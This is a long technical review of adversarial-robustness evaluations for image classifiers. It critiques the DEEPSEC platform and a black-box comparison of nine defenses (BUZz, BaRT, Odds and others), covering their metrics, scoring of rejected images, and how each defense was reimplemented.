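The counts in the third column follow from the success rates in Carlini's draft. When both attacks are scored out of 1,000 images, ILLC is about three times as effective as LLC. The LLC figure is a lower bound, because nobody tested the other 866 images on the defended network and a few might have succeeded.

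If every saved example has fooled the undefended network, this selection also sets that network's baseline accuracy to 0% under every attack, so almost any change to it will look like an improvement. Even the same network retrained from different starting weights, with no defense, would probably classify some of the images correctly. A fairer test would keep the examples that failed to fool the undefended network and score both networks on the full set.

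### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

An attacker who can try several attacks will use the one that works. Carlini therefore objects to ranking defenses by their average accuracy over many attacks. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that two defenses face three attacks within the same perturbation limit, and keep these accuracies:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst case |
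|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 90% | 88% | 8% | 62% | 8% |
| Defense B | 54% | 51% | 48% | 51% | 48% |

Defense A's average accuracy is 11 points higher than B's. But an attacker who knows about attack 3 leaves A with 8% accuracy and B with 48%. If the evaluator adds two more weak attacks, on which A scores 90% and B scores 54%, A's average rises to 73.2% and B's to 52.2%. A's lead nearly doubles, although neither defense has changed and their worst-case accuracies stay the same.

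Adding attacks can only lower the worst-case accuracy, and good attacks bring it closer to the true robust accuracy. Under the image-by-image scoring that Carlini and colleagues recommend, B's worst-case accuracy could fall below 48%, because attacks 1 and 3 may fool B on different images.

Ling and colleagues defended the average as a measure of practical security in a third GitHub thread, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019). They wrote that people consider Windows 10 safer than Windows XP, though neither is safe against every attack. Carlini answered that worst-case accuracy can also rank imperfect defenses. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 0.031, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues keeps about 45% accuracy and PixelDefend about 9%.

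The Windows comparison would work if the average reflected how often real attackers use each method. DEEPSEC's weights instead came from the attacks that Ling and colleagues happened to include, and no real attacker chooses among methods in those proportions. Carlini calculated that 50% of the weight fell on attacks that limit the largest change to a pixel, 45% on attacks that limit the Euclidean distance, and 5% on attacks that limit the number of altered pixels.

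### Limits that the defenses never promised to meet

DEEPSEC's mixture of attacks also included some outside the defenses' stated scope. Ling and colleagues tested PGD training on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.2 instead of the intended 0.031, and against attacks that limit a different kind of change. Testing a defense more harshly than its authors intended can be informative, but Carlini asks evaluators to say when they have done so.

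Some of the limits on per-pixel change were too wide to be meaningful. The tables include limits of 0.5 and 0.6, which are enough to turn any image gray. One table shows an attacker on MNIST doing worse with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2. That should be impossible, because a change of 0.2 is still allowed when the limit is 0.6. In the draft, Carlini traces a similar anomaly to the use of FGSM, which always changes pixels by the full amount allowed.

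The draft also objects to how Ling and colleagues compared the three detectors. They adjusted each detector's settings for each attack, aiming to keep false alarm rates similar, but a real defender must choose the settings before knowing which attack will come. The false alarm rates still ranged from 1.5% to 9.0%, so a detector could catch more adversarial examples by flagging more inputs overall. This objection does not appear in the final critique.

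### One mistake in every row

On a shared platform, a mistake in one attack spoils that attack's results for every defense, whereas a mistake by Carlini and Wagner in rebuilding a detector could spoil the result for that detector alone. DEEPSEC used its weak FGSM to generate examples for every complete defense it tested, and it did the same with the other three attacks that Carlini examined.

Testing every defense against the same faulty attack can change their ranking, because a weak attack raises some scores more than others. A defense that stops only weak attacks scores much higher than it would against the correct attack, while one that also stops strong attacks scores only a little higher. The shared training schedule also affected the scores unevenly, because it suited some defenses better than others.

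A common code base makes mistakes easier to find and fix. Carlini could investigate FGSM because Ling and colleagues had released their code and trained networks, and correcting one file would correct the attack for everyone. But this only helps if someone checks the code, and Carlini left 12 of the 16 attacks and 12 of the 13 defenses unexamined. He warned in the thread on adversarial training that his silence about the other defenses did not mean they were sound.

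### Replies and corrections

Ling and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to the critique, so their side of the argument comes from the three GitHub threads. There they conceded the mistake in the loss function but defended the transferred attacks, the averages and the equal training conditions.

It is unclear whether DEEPSEC's developers made the promised correction. According to the repository's description, they reconstructed all the code "for better readability and adaptability", but the description does not mention the loss function or any new results. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 15 open issues and dates the last code change to 21 May 2019.

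Carlini advised against using DEEPSEC to evaluate defenses until someone had confirmed the remaining implementations, but researchers kept using it. For example, *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022) tested on DEEPSEC and reported that larger networks were more robust, which supports Carlini's complaint about the small network used for PGD training.

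## Nine defenses against the same black-box attacker

DEEPSEC tested every defense on the same saved set of adversarial examples. In *Beware the Black-Box* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), Mahmood and colleagues instead made a new set for each defense, using a network trained to imitate that defense.

The nine defenses date from 2018 or later, and most come from leading conferences on machine learning and computer vision:

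- Ensemble Diversity (ADP) trains several networks together and penalizes them for ranking the wrong classes alike.
- Error Correcting Output Codes (ECOC) gives each class a string of bits and trains several networks to predict the bits, so an attacker has to flip many of them.
- Buffer Zones (BUZz) gives each of several networks its own secretly transformed copy of the image and rejects the image unless all the networks agree.
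- ComDefend compresses the image with one network, adds noise, and restores it with another before classification.
- Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of image operations.
- The distribution classifier randomly resizes and pads the image many times, and a small extra network decides from the spread of the answers.
- Feature distillation uses a modified JPEG compression that keeps the detail classifiers rely on and coarsens the rest.
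- The Odds Are Odd (Odds) adds noise to copies of the image and rejects it if the network's raw scores shift in a suspicious way.
- k-Winner-Take-All (k-WTA) replaces the activation function with one that keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes gradients unreliable.

The number after BUZz is the number of networks, and the number after BaRT is the number of transformations. Most of the original papers focused on white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented ADP, ECOC, Odds and k-WTA with white-box access, but these defenses might still have stopped an attacker without access to the parameters.

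### Training a substitute on the defense's answers

The attacker in this study has some of the training images and can send images to the defense, but sees only the final label. The attack takes five steps:

1. Send the images to the defense and record its labels, ignoring the original ones.
2. Train a substitute network on the images and the recorded labels.
3. Copy each image, shift every pixel of the copy by 0.1 in the direction that raises the substitute's score for the recorded label, and add the copies to the set.
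4. Repeat from the first step, training the substitute four times in all.
5. Run a white-box attack on the substitute and send the resulting images to the defense.

Each round doubles the set of images, so an attacker who starts with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images trains the last substitute on up to 400,000. The substitute is a small network with four convolutional layers, while the standard CIFAR-10 classifier was ResNet56, which has 56 layers.

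For the last step, Mahmood and colleagues used six methods, each in a targeted version, which aims for a particular wrong label, and an untargeted one. The methods included FGSM, BIM, PGD and the attack by Carlini and Wagner (C&W). The most effective against the undefended networks was the untargeted momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM in which each step also carries over some of the direction of earlier steps. The journal version of their paper gives the limit on the change to any pixel as 0.05 for CIFAR-10, which is wider than the usual 0.031, and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 grayscale pictures of clothing.

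They varied the attacker's strength by giving it 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. Under untargeted MIM, the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 79.3% when the attacker had 1% of the images to 25.9% when it had all of them. On Fashion-MNIST, a quarter of the images had nearly the full effect, with accuracy falling from 47.5% at 1% to 13.5% at 25% and 11.1% at 100%.

They also ran a "pure" black-box attack, which trains the substitute on the original labels and never queries the defense. It produces the same adversarial examples for every defense, much as DEEPSEC did. On CIFAR-10, k-WTA kept 38.5% accuracy under the pure MIM attack and 13.5% under the full-strength attack with queries. ADP fell from 38.5% to 14.7%. Without the queries, both defenses would have looked about as good as the undefended network, but they were worse.

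The attack with queries, which Mahmood and colleagues call adaptive, does adapt in that its substitute model learns from the defense. But the procedure is the same for all nine defenses and includes nothing designed to exploit a particular mechanism. They also left out attacks that use queries but no substitute, on the grounds that even a little randomness disrupts such attacks. That is a good reason to omit them for BaRT, but a weaker one for defenses with fixed behavior, such as ECOC and k-WTA.

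### Retraining allowed, adversarial training excluded

Mahmood and colleagues retrained a network only when the defense required it. BaRT and BUZz needed retraining because they distort images heavily. ADP, ECOC, k-WTA and the distribution classifier needed it because they change the training procedure or part of the network. ComDefend, feature distillation and Odds work with the existing classifier.

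Mahmood and colleagues did not use adversarial training with any defense, which they treated as a confounder. They wanted to know how much each defense improves security on its own, and they say they were not trying to make each one as strong as possible.

The rule applies only to classifier training, so a defense may still use adversarial examples for other purposes. Odds, for instance, uses adversarial examples made by PGD to help set its rejection thresholds. Removing these examples would have disabled the defense, as it would have for the detectors that Grosse and Gong trained on adversarial examples.

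The rule can't show what a mechanism would add to an adversarially trained network, and it doesn't control for other differences between a defense and the undefended baseline. BUZz-8 has eight networks and the baseline has one, so BUZz-8's measured improvement includes any effect of the extra networks.

### The results

The study's measure is the defense accuracy improvement, $A = D - V$. For BUZz-8 on CIFAR-10, under untargeted MIM at full strength, the defended accuracy $D$ is 92.6% and the undefended accuracy $V$ is 25.9%, so

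$$A = 92.6 - 25.9 = 66.7 \text{ points}.$$

The table gives the results under this attack for one version of each defense. The last column has the corresponding gains on Fashion-MNIST, where $V$ is 11.1%.

| Defense | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | $D$, CIFAR-10 | $A$, CIFAR-10 | $A$, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 25.9% | – | – |
| BUZz-8 | 75.7% | 92.6% | +66.7 | +80.9 |
| Odds | 71.4% | 57.8% | +31.9 | +2.4 |
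| BaRT-4 | 75.1% | 44.3% | +18.4 | +27.3 |
| Feature distillation | 71.3% | 39.7% | +13.8 | −4.3 |
| ComDefend | 88.5% | 34.3% | +8.4 | +7.4 |
| Distribution classifier | 83.2% | 24.9% | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| ECOC | 89.1% | 22.9% | −3.0 | +7.4 |
| ADP | 94.3% | 14.7% | −11.2 | −0.7 |
| k-WTA | 87.5% | 13.5% | −12.4 | −4.8 |

Mahmood and colleagues count a gain below 25 points as marginal. On CIFAR-10, all nine defenses except BUZz and Odds stay below that mark under every full-strength attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the exceptions are BUZz and BaRT. Odds gains almost nothing there, so testing it on only one of the two datasets would have been misleading.

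Small differences in the table mean little. Mahmood and colleagues used 1,000 images per defense when they compared the two kinds of attack on Fashion-MNIST. With samples of that size, chance alone could easily move $A$ by three or four points, and training a new substitute might move it further. The losses for ADP and k-WTA on CIFAR-10 are too large to explain this way. Mahmood and colleagues have no explanation for ADP's loss. They attribute k-WTA's loss to its lower clean accuracy, which they trace to a difference in software, but its clean accuracy was only five points lower and it lost 12 points under attack.

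One entry in the detailed results looks like a failed run. In the Fashion-MNIST test at 25% strength, k-WTA's clean accuracy is 85 points below the undefended network's. At every other strength the difference is half a point.

A defense can also pass the 25-point mark and still fail against most attacks. Mahmood and colleagues justify the mark with an example in which the undefended network keeps 40%, so a gain of 25 points makes the attack fail more than half the time. On Fashion-MNIST, the undefended network kept only 11.1%. BaRT-6, the best version of BaRT there under untargeted MIM, gained 30.6 points, which counts as a significant improvement, but it reached only 41.7%, so the attack still succeeded on most images.

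### A changes when the undefended network changes

Since $A$ is a difference, it can rise while the defense itself gets worse. On CIFAR-10 this happened to BUZz-8 and Odds as the attacker received more data:

| Share of training data | $V$ | $D$, BUZz-8 | $A$, BUZz-8 | $D$, Odds | $A$, Odds | $D$, BaRT-10 | $A$, BaRT-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 99.3% | +20.0 | 89.7% | +10.4 | 46.8% | −32.5 |
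| 25% | 59.7% | 97.1% | +37.4 | 75.8% | +16.1 | 38.9% | −20.8 |
| 50% | 42.6% | 94.7% | +52.1 | 61.1% | +18.5 | 41.8% | −0.8 |
| 75% | 39.2% | 94.2% | +55.0 | 58.8% | +19.6 | 39.1% | −0.1 |
| 100% | 25.9% | 92.6% | +66.7 | 57.8% | +31.9 | 38.2% | +12.3 |

Odds lost 32 points of accuracy between the weakest attacker and the strongest, but its $A$ tripled because the undefended network lost 53 points. BaRT-10 gets more than half the images wrong against both weak and strong attackers. Its accuracy changed by less than nine points over the whole range, but its $A$ rose from −32.5 to +12.3, so a reader who saw only $A$ might conclude that BaRT-10 harms the network against weak attackers and protects it against strong ones.

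A clearer case is the untargeted C&W attack at full strength, which hardly works in this setting. The undefended network keeps 98.6% and BaRT-10 keeps 58.1%, so BaRT-10's $A$ is −40.5 points, one of the worst scores on CIFAR-10. But even without an attack, BaRT-10's ten transformations reduce accuracy from 92.8% to 48.7%, a loss of 44.1 points.

This is clearer under the pure version of the C&W attack, where BaRT-10 labeled 46.6% of the altered images correctly, only two points below its clean accuracy, and its $A$ was −45.7. Nearly all of that deficit is accuracy the defense also loses on unaltered images. Mahmood and colleagues seem to have expected this, because they say that when $V$ is near 99%, a good defense can only be asked not to make things worse. A negative $A$ under a weak attack mostly reflects the loss on unaltered images, which the clean accuracy shows more directly.

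### Where the lost clean accuracy goes

BaRT-10's loss of clean accuracy lowered its result under the C&W attack, but feature distillation's did not. Feature distillation labels only 71.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, yet its accuracy under the same attack at full strength is 96.6%. It can't reject images, so the test must have left out most of the images it mislabels without an attack. In the pure attack, which uses the same images for every defense, its accuracy was 67.5%. Its $A$ under C&W is therefore −2.0 points in the full-strength results and −24.8 in the pure-attack results.

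The attack setup comes from *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced BUZz. That paper uses the same counting rule, measuring attack success only on images that the defense labels correctly when they are unaltered. The rule is reasonable for measuring an attack, since a mislabeled image needs no attack, but it hides the loss of clean accuracy for any defense that always gives the same answer for the same image. It hides less of BaRT's loss because BaRT draws new transformations for each query and may mislabel an image that it labeled correctly before.

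The BUZz paper makes up for this with a different metric:

$$\delta = p - (p-\gamma)(1-\alpha) = \gamma + (p-\gamma)\,\alpha.$$

Here $p$ is the undefended network's clean accuracy, $\gamma$ is the clean accuracy the defense gives up, and $\alpha$ is the attack's success rate on the images the defense gets right. The product $(p-\gamma)(1-\alpha)$ is the share of all test images that the defense labels correctly without an attack and on which the attack fails. A smaller $\delta$ is better, and giving up clean accuracy raises $\delta$ unless $\alpha$ falls enough to offset the loss.

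The later comparison dropped $\delta$ in favor of $A$. If the full-strength results follow the counting rule, then $D = 1-\alpha$, and multiplying $D$ by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that survive:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | $D$ under MIM | Share of all images | Gain in that share | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 25.9% | 24.0% | – | – |
| BUZz-8 | 75.7% | 92.6% | 70.1% | +46.0 | +66.7 |
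| BUZz-2 | 85.1% | 75.2% | 64.0% | +39.9 | +49.3 |
| Odds | 71.4% | 57.8% | 41.3% | +17.2 | +31.9 |
| Feature distillation | 71.3% | 39.7% | 28.3% | +4.3 | +13.8 |

BUZz is still clearly the best, but its advantage from using eight networks instead of two shrinks from 17 points to six. Odds drops to 17.2 points. If the 25-point mark were applied to these figures, only BUZz would pass it on CIFAR-10.

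Mahmood and colleagues report each defense's clean accuracy next to its $A$, and they stress that no defense in the study achieved a large gain without losing some clean accuracy. Readers can therefore do this calculation themselves, but the headline figures don't include it.

### Scoring an image that the defense refuses to label

BUZz and Odds can reject an image instead of labeling it. The study counts an attack on them as successful only if the defense accepts the altered image and mislabels it, so rejecting an altered image counts as a success for the defense. Rejecting an unaltered image lowers the defense's clean accuracy.

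This makes BUZz-8 appear to do better under attack in the pure C&W test, where it scores 99.8% on altered images and 75.7% on unaltered ones. The altered images fool other networks so rarely that they are almost like ordinary test images. BUZz-8 probably rejects about a quarter of both sets, and the scoring counts those rejections as errors on unaltered images and as successes on altered ones.

A defense that rejected every input would score 100% under any attack. Against the pure MIM attack on CIFAR-10, which leaves the undefended network at 38.4%, its $A$ would be 61.6 points, higher than BUZz-8's 50.8. Only its clean accuracy of zero would show that it is useless.

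Counting a rejection as a success makes sense when few images are rejected and a person can look at them. But BUZz-8 fails to label 24% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 7% for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner had asked designers of detectors to report results at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Comparing Odds and BUZz at an equal rate of false rejections would be much more informative than comparing their values of $A$, because each could then gain only by rejecting the right images.

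The BUZz paper contains a useful test of how much rejection achieves without the rest of the defense. Besides the versions with several networks, Mahmood and colleagues tried a single ordinary network that rejects any image on which its confidence is below a threshold. This version has no secret transformations and needs no retraining. The CIFAR-10 results for the most successful untargeted attack were:

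| Version | Clean accuracy lost | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| BUZz-2 | 8 points | 32% |
| One network, threshold 0.95 | 7 points | 23% |
| BUZz-4 | 12 points | 14% |
| One network, threshold 0.99 | 14 points | 11% |
| BUZz-8 | 17 points | 7% |

The single network with a 0.95 threshold beats BUZz-2 on both measures. At 0.99 it falls between BUZz-4 and BUZz-8, with about the same $\delta$. On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit could therefore come from refusing doubtful images, and the transformations may add little. Mahmood and colleagues found that thresholds alone gave only limited security on Fashion-MNIST, so the extra networks seem to help there. They point out that an attacker could beat a single network's threshold by making adversarial examples that the substitute classifies with high confidence.

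The later comparison tested only BUZz-2 and BUZz-8, without the thresholded network. The comparison also barred adversarial training, which keeps that outside technique from inflating the scores. But BUZz combines transformations, several networks and rejection, and $A$ is a single score for the whole combination.

Rejection may also limit the attacker's training data, because the substitute has no label for "rejected" and so can't be trained on rejected images. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that this is why, on Fashion-MNIST, BUZz-8 was the only defense against which querying did not improve the attack. On CIFAR-10, the pure attack also worked better than the attack with queries against both versions of BUZz. BUZz-8 kept 89.2% under pure MIM and 92.6% under MIM with queries.

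The same thing happened with BaRT-7, which kept 37.5% under the pure attack and 42.6% under the other, although BaRT never rejects anything. Its clean accuracy is only 61%, so the attacker may have trained the substitute on too many wrong labels. A real attacker would choose the more effective of the two attacks for each target. BUZz-8 would then keep 89.2% and the undefended network 25.9%, making the gain 63.3 points instead of 66.7.

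### BUZz and its designers

Three of the comparison's four authors, Mahmood, van Dijk and Nguyen, also designed BUZz. The comparison refers to BUZz's designers in the third person, so a reader has to check the names in the reference list to notice the overlap. Mahmood and colleagues write that they "strictly follow" the BUZz paper's attack setup, including the substitute's architecture, the training settings and the number of rounds.

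BUZz therefore had advantages that the other eight defenses lacked. Its designers built it to stop this kind of attacker, and they say that finding suitable transformations took "significant time and effort". Most of the other defenses were designed mainly against white-box attacks. They had to be rebuilt or adapted for the comparison, in several cases for a dataset that their designers had never used. These differences can affect the scores even if nobody deliberately favors their own method.

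The high score for BUZz-8 also nearly repeats an earlier result. In 2019 Mahmood and colleagues reported that the best attack succeeded on 7% of CIFAR-10 images, and the later study's 92.6% corresponds to an attack success rate of 7.4%. This agreement is good evidence that the two experiments ran the same way, but weak evidence of how BUZz would do against a different attack, particularly one designed to break it.

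None of this makes the result wrong. BUZz faced the same attack as the others, its lead is far larger than tuning would normally explain, and the code is public. Its basic idea is also plausible. Each network in BUZz applies its own fixed transformation $Ax+b$ and then resizes the result. If an attacker adds a change $\eta$ to the image, the network receives

$$A(x+\eta)+b = (Ax+b) + A\eta,$$

so every network sees a different version of the change. An attack has to push all of them to the same wrong label, or BUZz rejects the image. This protection depends on keeping the parameters secret, and its designers set white-box attacks aside from the start.

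A tougher test would let the attacker use knowledge of the defense's design. The BUZz paper treats that design as public and only the parameters as secret, so an attacker could train several substitutes with random transformations of their own and look for changes that fool all of them. The attacker could also train a substitute to recognize images that BUZz would reject. Mahmood and colleagues decided against this because it would complicate the attack, and they leave open whether it would work better.

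Attacks that use only queries are another gap. In 2019 Mahmood and colleagues excluded the kind that sees only final labels, saying that it needs more queries and performs worse than the pure attack. That may not be true of newer attacks of this kind. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) attacked eight classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a ballot bubble. With changes limited to 16 brightness levels per pixel, one of the classifiers, a transformer network, kept 100% accuracy against an attack through a substitute model but fell to 49.4% against ADBA, a query attack that sees only labels.

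That result shows that resistance to a substitute attack can be a poor guide to resistance to other black-box attacks. It doesn't show that BUZz would fail, because the networks were undefended and the task had only two classes. Acharya and colleagues also tried barrier zones, a defense that combines several models, but Mahmood is a coauthor, so their study isn't an independent test of this line of work either.

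## How the nine defenses were rebuilt

Each score in the black-box comparison measures the program that Mahmood and colleagues ran. For most of the nine defenses, that program differs from the one the designers tested. Mahmood and colleagues describe many of the differences in their appendix. For some defenses, they had to write the code from a paper. For others, they ported released code, meaning they adapted it to another dataset or network.

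| Defense | What they started from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| BaRT | Code snippets in the paper, designers' advice | New training recipe, one altered transformation, new datasets |
| Distribution classifier | Code for one component, designers' advice | The rest written anew |
| Odds | Code for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Own implementation, with the code as a guide |
| Feature distillation | Code for ImageNet | New settings for smaller images |
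| ADP | Training code | Their own network |
| ECOC | Training and testing code | New dataset (Fashion-MNIST) |
| ComDefend | Code and trained models | Their own classifier behind it |
| k-WTA | Not stated | Not stated |
| BUZz | Three of the authors' own earlier work | Not stated |

The undefended network for Fashion-MNIST was a VGG16, an older design with 16 layers and 93.6% clean accuracy.

### BaRT without its code

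BaRT's designers released no working program, so Mahmood and colleagues wrote to them and followed their advice as closely as possible. The code snippets in the BaRT paper rely on version 14.0.0 of scikit-image, an image-processing library. The closest version that worked with the group's other software was 14.4.0, so the group had to make two changes.

Mahmood and colleagues also rewrote a denoising step that uses wavelets, which break an image into patterns at different scales, because the original code was invalid in the newer version. The rewritten step has different, less random parameters. Less randomness makes a defense slightly easier to predict, but this step is only one of BaRT's many operations.

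The other change fixed crashes. Some sequences of transformations produced images containing undefined numbers, and BaRT's designers confirmed that their code failed on newer versions of the library. The rebuilt version draws a new sequence whenever this happens. With five transformations per image, it happened for 47 of the 50,000 training images (0.094%). Mahmood and colleagues give no count for ten transformations, but even ten times that rate would be under 1%, too little to matter for the scores.

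Fashion-MNIST required a third change. Two of BaRT's ten groups of transformations alter colors or convert the image to gray, so they are of no use on images that are already gray. The strongest version is therefore BaRT-8 on Fashion-MNIST and BaRT-10 on CIFAR-10.

### Two ways to train it

The training procedure made a much larger difference. BaRT's designers started with a network already trained on ImageNet, then trained it for 50 more passes on transformed images, with up to five random transformations per image. Mahmood and colleagues first did the same with networks already trained on their own two datasets. The test accuracy was low, so they tried training new networks on transformed images from the start.

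| Dataset | Recipe | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training, then transformed images | 98.87% | 62.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Transformed images from the start | – | 70.53% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary training, then transformed images | 98.84% | 77.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Transformed images from the start | – | 80.41% |

With the published recipe, training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36 points higher than test accuracy, so the network had largely memorized its training images. One possible cause is that the group generated the transformed images once and reused them, which would let the network memorize those particular distortions. That would not help at test time, because BaRT draws new distortions for every test image.

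The second recipe changed the training as well as the starting point. On CIFAR-10, the new network trained on transformed images for 200 passes instead of 50, and the Keras library added random variation to the training images. The longer training and the added variation could each account for some of the eight-point gain, so the published recipe might have done as well with both.

Which of these two networks counts as the BaRT defense depends on whether a defense is defined by its paper's recipe or by its mechanism. Under the first definition, the network trained with the published recipe has the better claim, although BaRT's designers wrote that recipe for ImageNet. Under the second, BaRT consists of randomly transforming each image before classifying it, and training only makes the network usable, so the better-trained network is the fairer test. Mahmood and colleagues chose the better-trained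 network, which seems right, and reported both results so that readers can see how much difference the choice made.

The same argument would not justify the changes that Ling and colleagues made to PGD adversarial training in DEEPSEC. BaRT's random transformations stay the same however the network learned to cope with them, but adversarial training is itself a training recipe, so changing the recipe changes the mechanism.

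Mahmood and colleagues attacked only the second version. If the eight-point difference in clean accuracy carried over to accuracy under attack, it could change how some defenses rank. ComDefend and feature distillation, for instance, are only about five points apart on CIFAR-10.

### Transformations made for larger pictures

The way the group rebuilt BaRT-10 may also partly explain its clean accuracy of 48.7% on CIFAR-10. If the group kept the designers' range of zero to five transformations during training, BaRT-7 and BaRT-10 had to classify images more distorted than any they were trained on. The effect was probably small, because the accuracy lost per added transformation hardly changes beyond five. Each added transformation lowers accuracy by about 3.5 points between BaRT-1 and BaRT-4, 4.7 between BaRT-4 and BaRT-7, and 4.2 between BaRT-7 and BaRT-10.

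Image size is a more likely cause. BaRT's designers tested it only on ImageNet, whose pictures usually have 50,176 pixels, 49 times as many as CIFAR-10's 1,024. Swirling or compressing such a small picture can easily destroy what little detail it has. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that anyone using such a defense must choose the transformations separately for each dataset to keep clean accuracy from falling too far. They did not do this for BaRT on CIFAR-10, so their scores there are for the ImageNet transformations, and a version designed for small pictures might do better.

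### The missing control

Comparing BaRT with the undefended network changes two things at once, because BaRT's network trained on transformed images and also receives transformed images during the test. Training on noisy, recompressed and distorted pictures may by itself make a network less sensitive to an attacker's small changes. To separate the two effects, an evaluator needs a network trained on transformed images and tested without any transformation:

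| | Tested on untransformed images | Tested on transformed images |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on ordinary images** | Undefended network | Transformations without retraining |
| **Trained on transformed images** | Missing control | BaRT |

Let $C$ be the control network's accuracy under the same attack procedure. BaRT's defense accuracy improvement then splits into two parts:

$$A = D - V = (D - C) + (C - V).$$

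The first part, $D-C$, is what the random transformations add at test time, and the second, $C-V$, is what training on transformed images adds. Mahmood and colleagues report only the sum. The control would have taken little extra work, since they already had the trained network and only needed to switch off the transformations and repeat the attack.

Some of their results hint that the second part could be large. These are BaRT's gains under the full-strength untargeted MIM attack:

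| Dataset | 1 transformation | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +13.9 | +18.4 | – | +16.7 | – | +12.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +22.8 | +27.3 | +30.6 | – | +25.4 | – |

On both datasets, a single transformation achieves about three quarters of the best gain. Going from no transformations to one also introduces retraining. If the random transformations caused most of the gain, more of them should help more, at least until the image became unrecognizable. This pattern suggests that retraining causes most of the gain but doesn't prove it, because one random transformation might be enough to disrupt most of the attacker's changes.

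The control would also test an explanation from Mahmood and colleagues. The distribution classifier randomly resizes and pads images, yet it gained nothing on CIFAR-10. They suggest that BaRT did better because it has many more kinds of transformation and because its whole network is retrained, whereas the distribution classifier leaves the main network almost unchanged. These two differences correspond to the two parts of the formula, and without $C$ nobody can tell which matters more.

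BUZz needs a similar control because its networks also train on transformed images. Removing the transformations from BUZz would also require deciding what to do about its rejections, so BaRT is the simpler case.

### The distribution classifier

The released code for the distribution classifier covered only the small network that makes the final decision. Mahmood and colleagues contacted the designers, received training advice and a version of that network, and wrote the rest themselves.

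The finished defense classifies many randomly resized and padded copies of each image. For each of the ten classes, it collects the probabilities that the main network assigned across the copies and turns them into a smooth distribution. The small network takes these distributions as input and outputs a label. Mahmood and colleagues trained the small network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images, that the main network labeled correctly.

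This rebuild has the best check in the appendix. On 5,000 test images that the undefended network labeled correctly, the defense kept 87.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 97.76% on Fashion-MNIST, which the appendix describes as consistent with the original paper. The agreement makes a serious mistake in the main steps unlikely. The check does not cover how the defense behaves under attack. Carlini and Wagner checked this for their rebuilt detectors by first running the weak attacks from the original papers.

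Mahmood and colleagues also measured random resizing and padding without the small network. Adding the network raised clean accuracy from about 71% to about 83% on all CIFAR-10 test images, and from about 82% to 92% on Fashion-MNIST. The network, which is the designers' new component, therefore restores much of the clean accuracy lost to resizing. There is no corresponding test under attack, so its contribution to robustness is unknown.

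Two details in the description might have affected the scores. The group used the same resizing range against every attack, though the original paper suggested it for one attack, an iterative version of FGSM. The group also reports making 50 copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 100 of each Fashion-MNIST image for training, but 100 and 50 for testing, while stating that the testing numbers match the training ones. Either this is a writing error, or the small network received smoother distributions in testing than in training for CIFAR-10 and rougher ones for Fashion-MNIST.

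### One hundred settings for feature distillation

JPEG compression divides an image into patterns of different frequencies and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some step size. A larger step removes more of the attacker's change but also more of the picture. Feature distillation uses a small step for the frequencies that classifiers rely on most and a large step for the rest.

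The defense's designers released code for ImageNet, with steps of 30 and 20. Mahmood and colleagues reasonably assumed that small images would need different values, so they tried every combination of ten values for each step, from 10 to 100, and measured accuracy on clean images and on 500 adversarial examples. For CIFAR-10 they picked steps of 70 and 40, which gave 71.4% clean accuracy and 21.2% accuracy under attack. They say they chose this pair arbitrarily from several that balanced the two accuracies decently.

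The 500 examples came from FGSM, a weak one-step attack, run on the undefended network after one round of the compression. Mahmood and colleagues used FGSM because the designers had also tuned their defense with it. But the main comparison used a different attacker and, for the headline results, the stronger MIM attack. The best steps against FGSM may not be the best against MIM, and a different pair might have reduced clean accuracy by much less than 21 points. The 100 combinations presumably included the published pair of 30 and 20, but the group did not use it in the main comparison.

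On Fashion-MNIST, no combination did well on both measures. The group again used 70 and 40, which gave the highest accuracy under attack, at only 9%. They had tuned against changes of 0.15 per pixel, while the main comparison allowed 0.1. Tuning against a larger change than the defense will face favors coarser compression, which lowers clean accuracy. The clean accuracy is also uncertain, because the appendix gives 89.34% for the chosen settings but the loss listed in the results implies 85.3%.

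The descriptions of the two steps also conflict, which is a more serious problem. According to the main text of the appendix, the first step, 70, applies to the frequencies that classifiers need less, and the second, 40, to those they need more. The caption of the accompanying plot reverses this. If the program used the caption's assignment, it compressed the more useful frequencies harder, contrary to what the designers intended. That would help explain the large loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The code is public, so a reader could check which assignment it uses.

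### Borrowed networks and a mismatched baseline

For ADP, Mahmood and colleagues kept the designers' training code and the published weights for its two penalty terms, but trained three copies of their own ResNet56 or VGG16. Each copy is therefore comparable with the single undefended network. Reusing the penalty weights assumes that values chosen for one network suit another, and they report no search for better ones.

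ComDefend needed the least rebuilding because its designers had released trained compression and reconstruction networks. Mahmood and colleagues placed these networks in front of their own classifiers. A supporting library was incompatible with their other software, so they copied the library's source code into their program.

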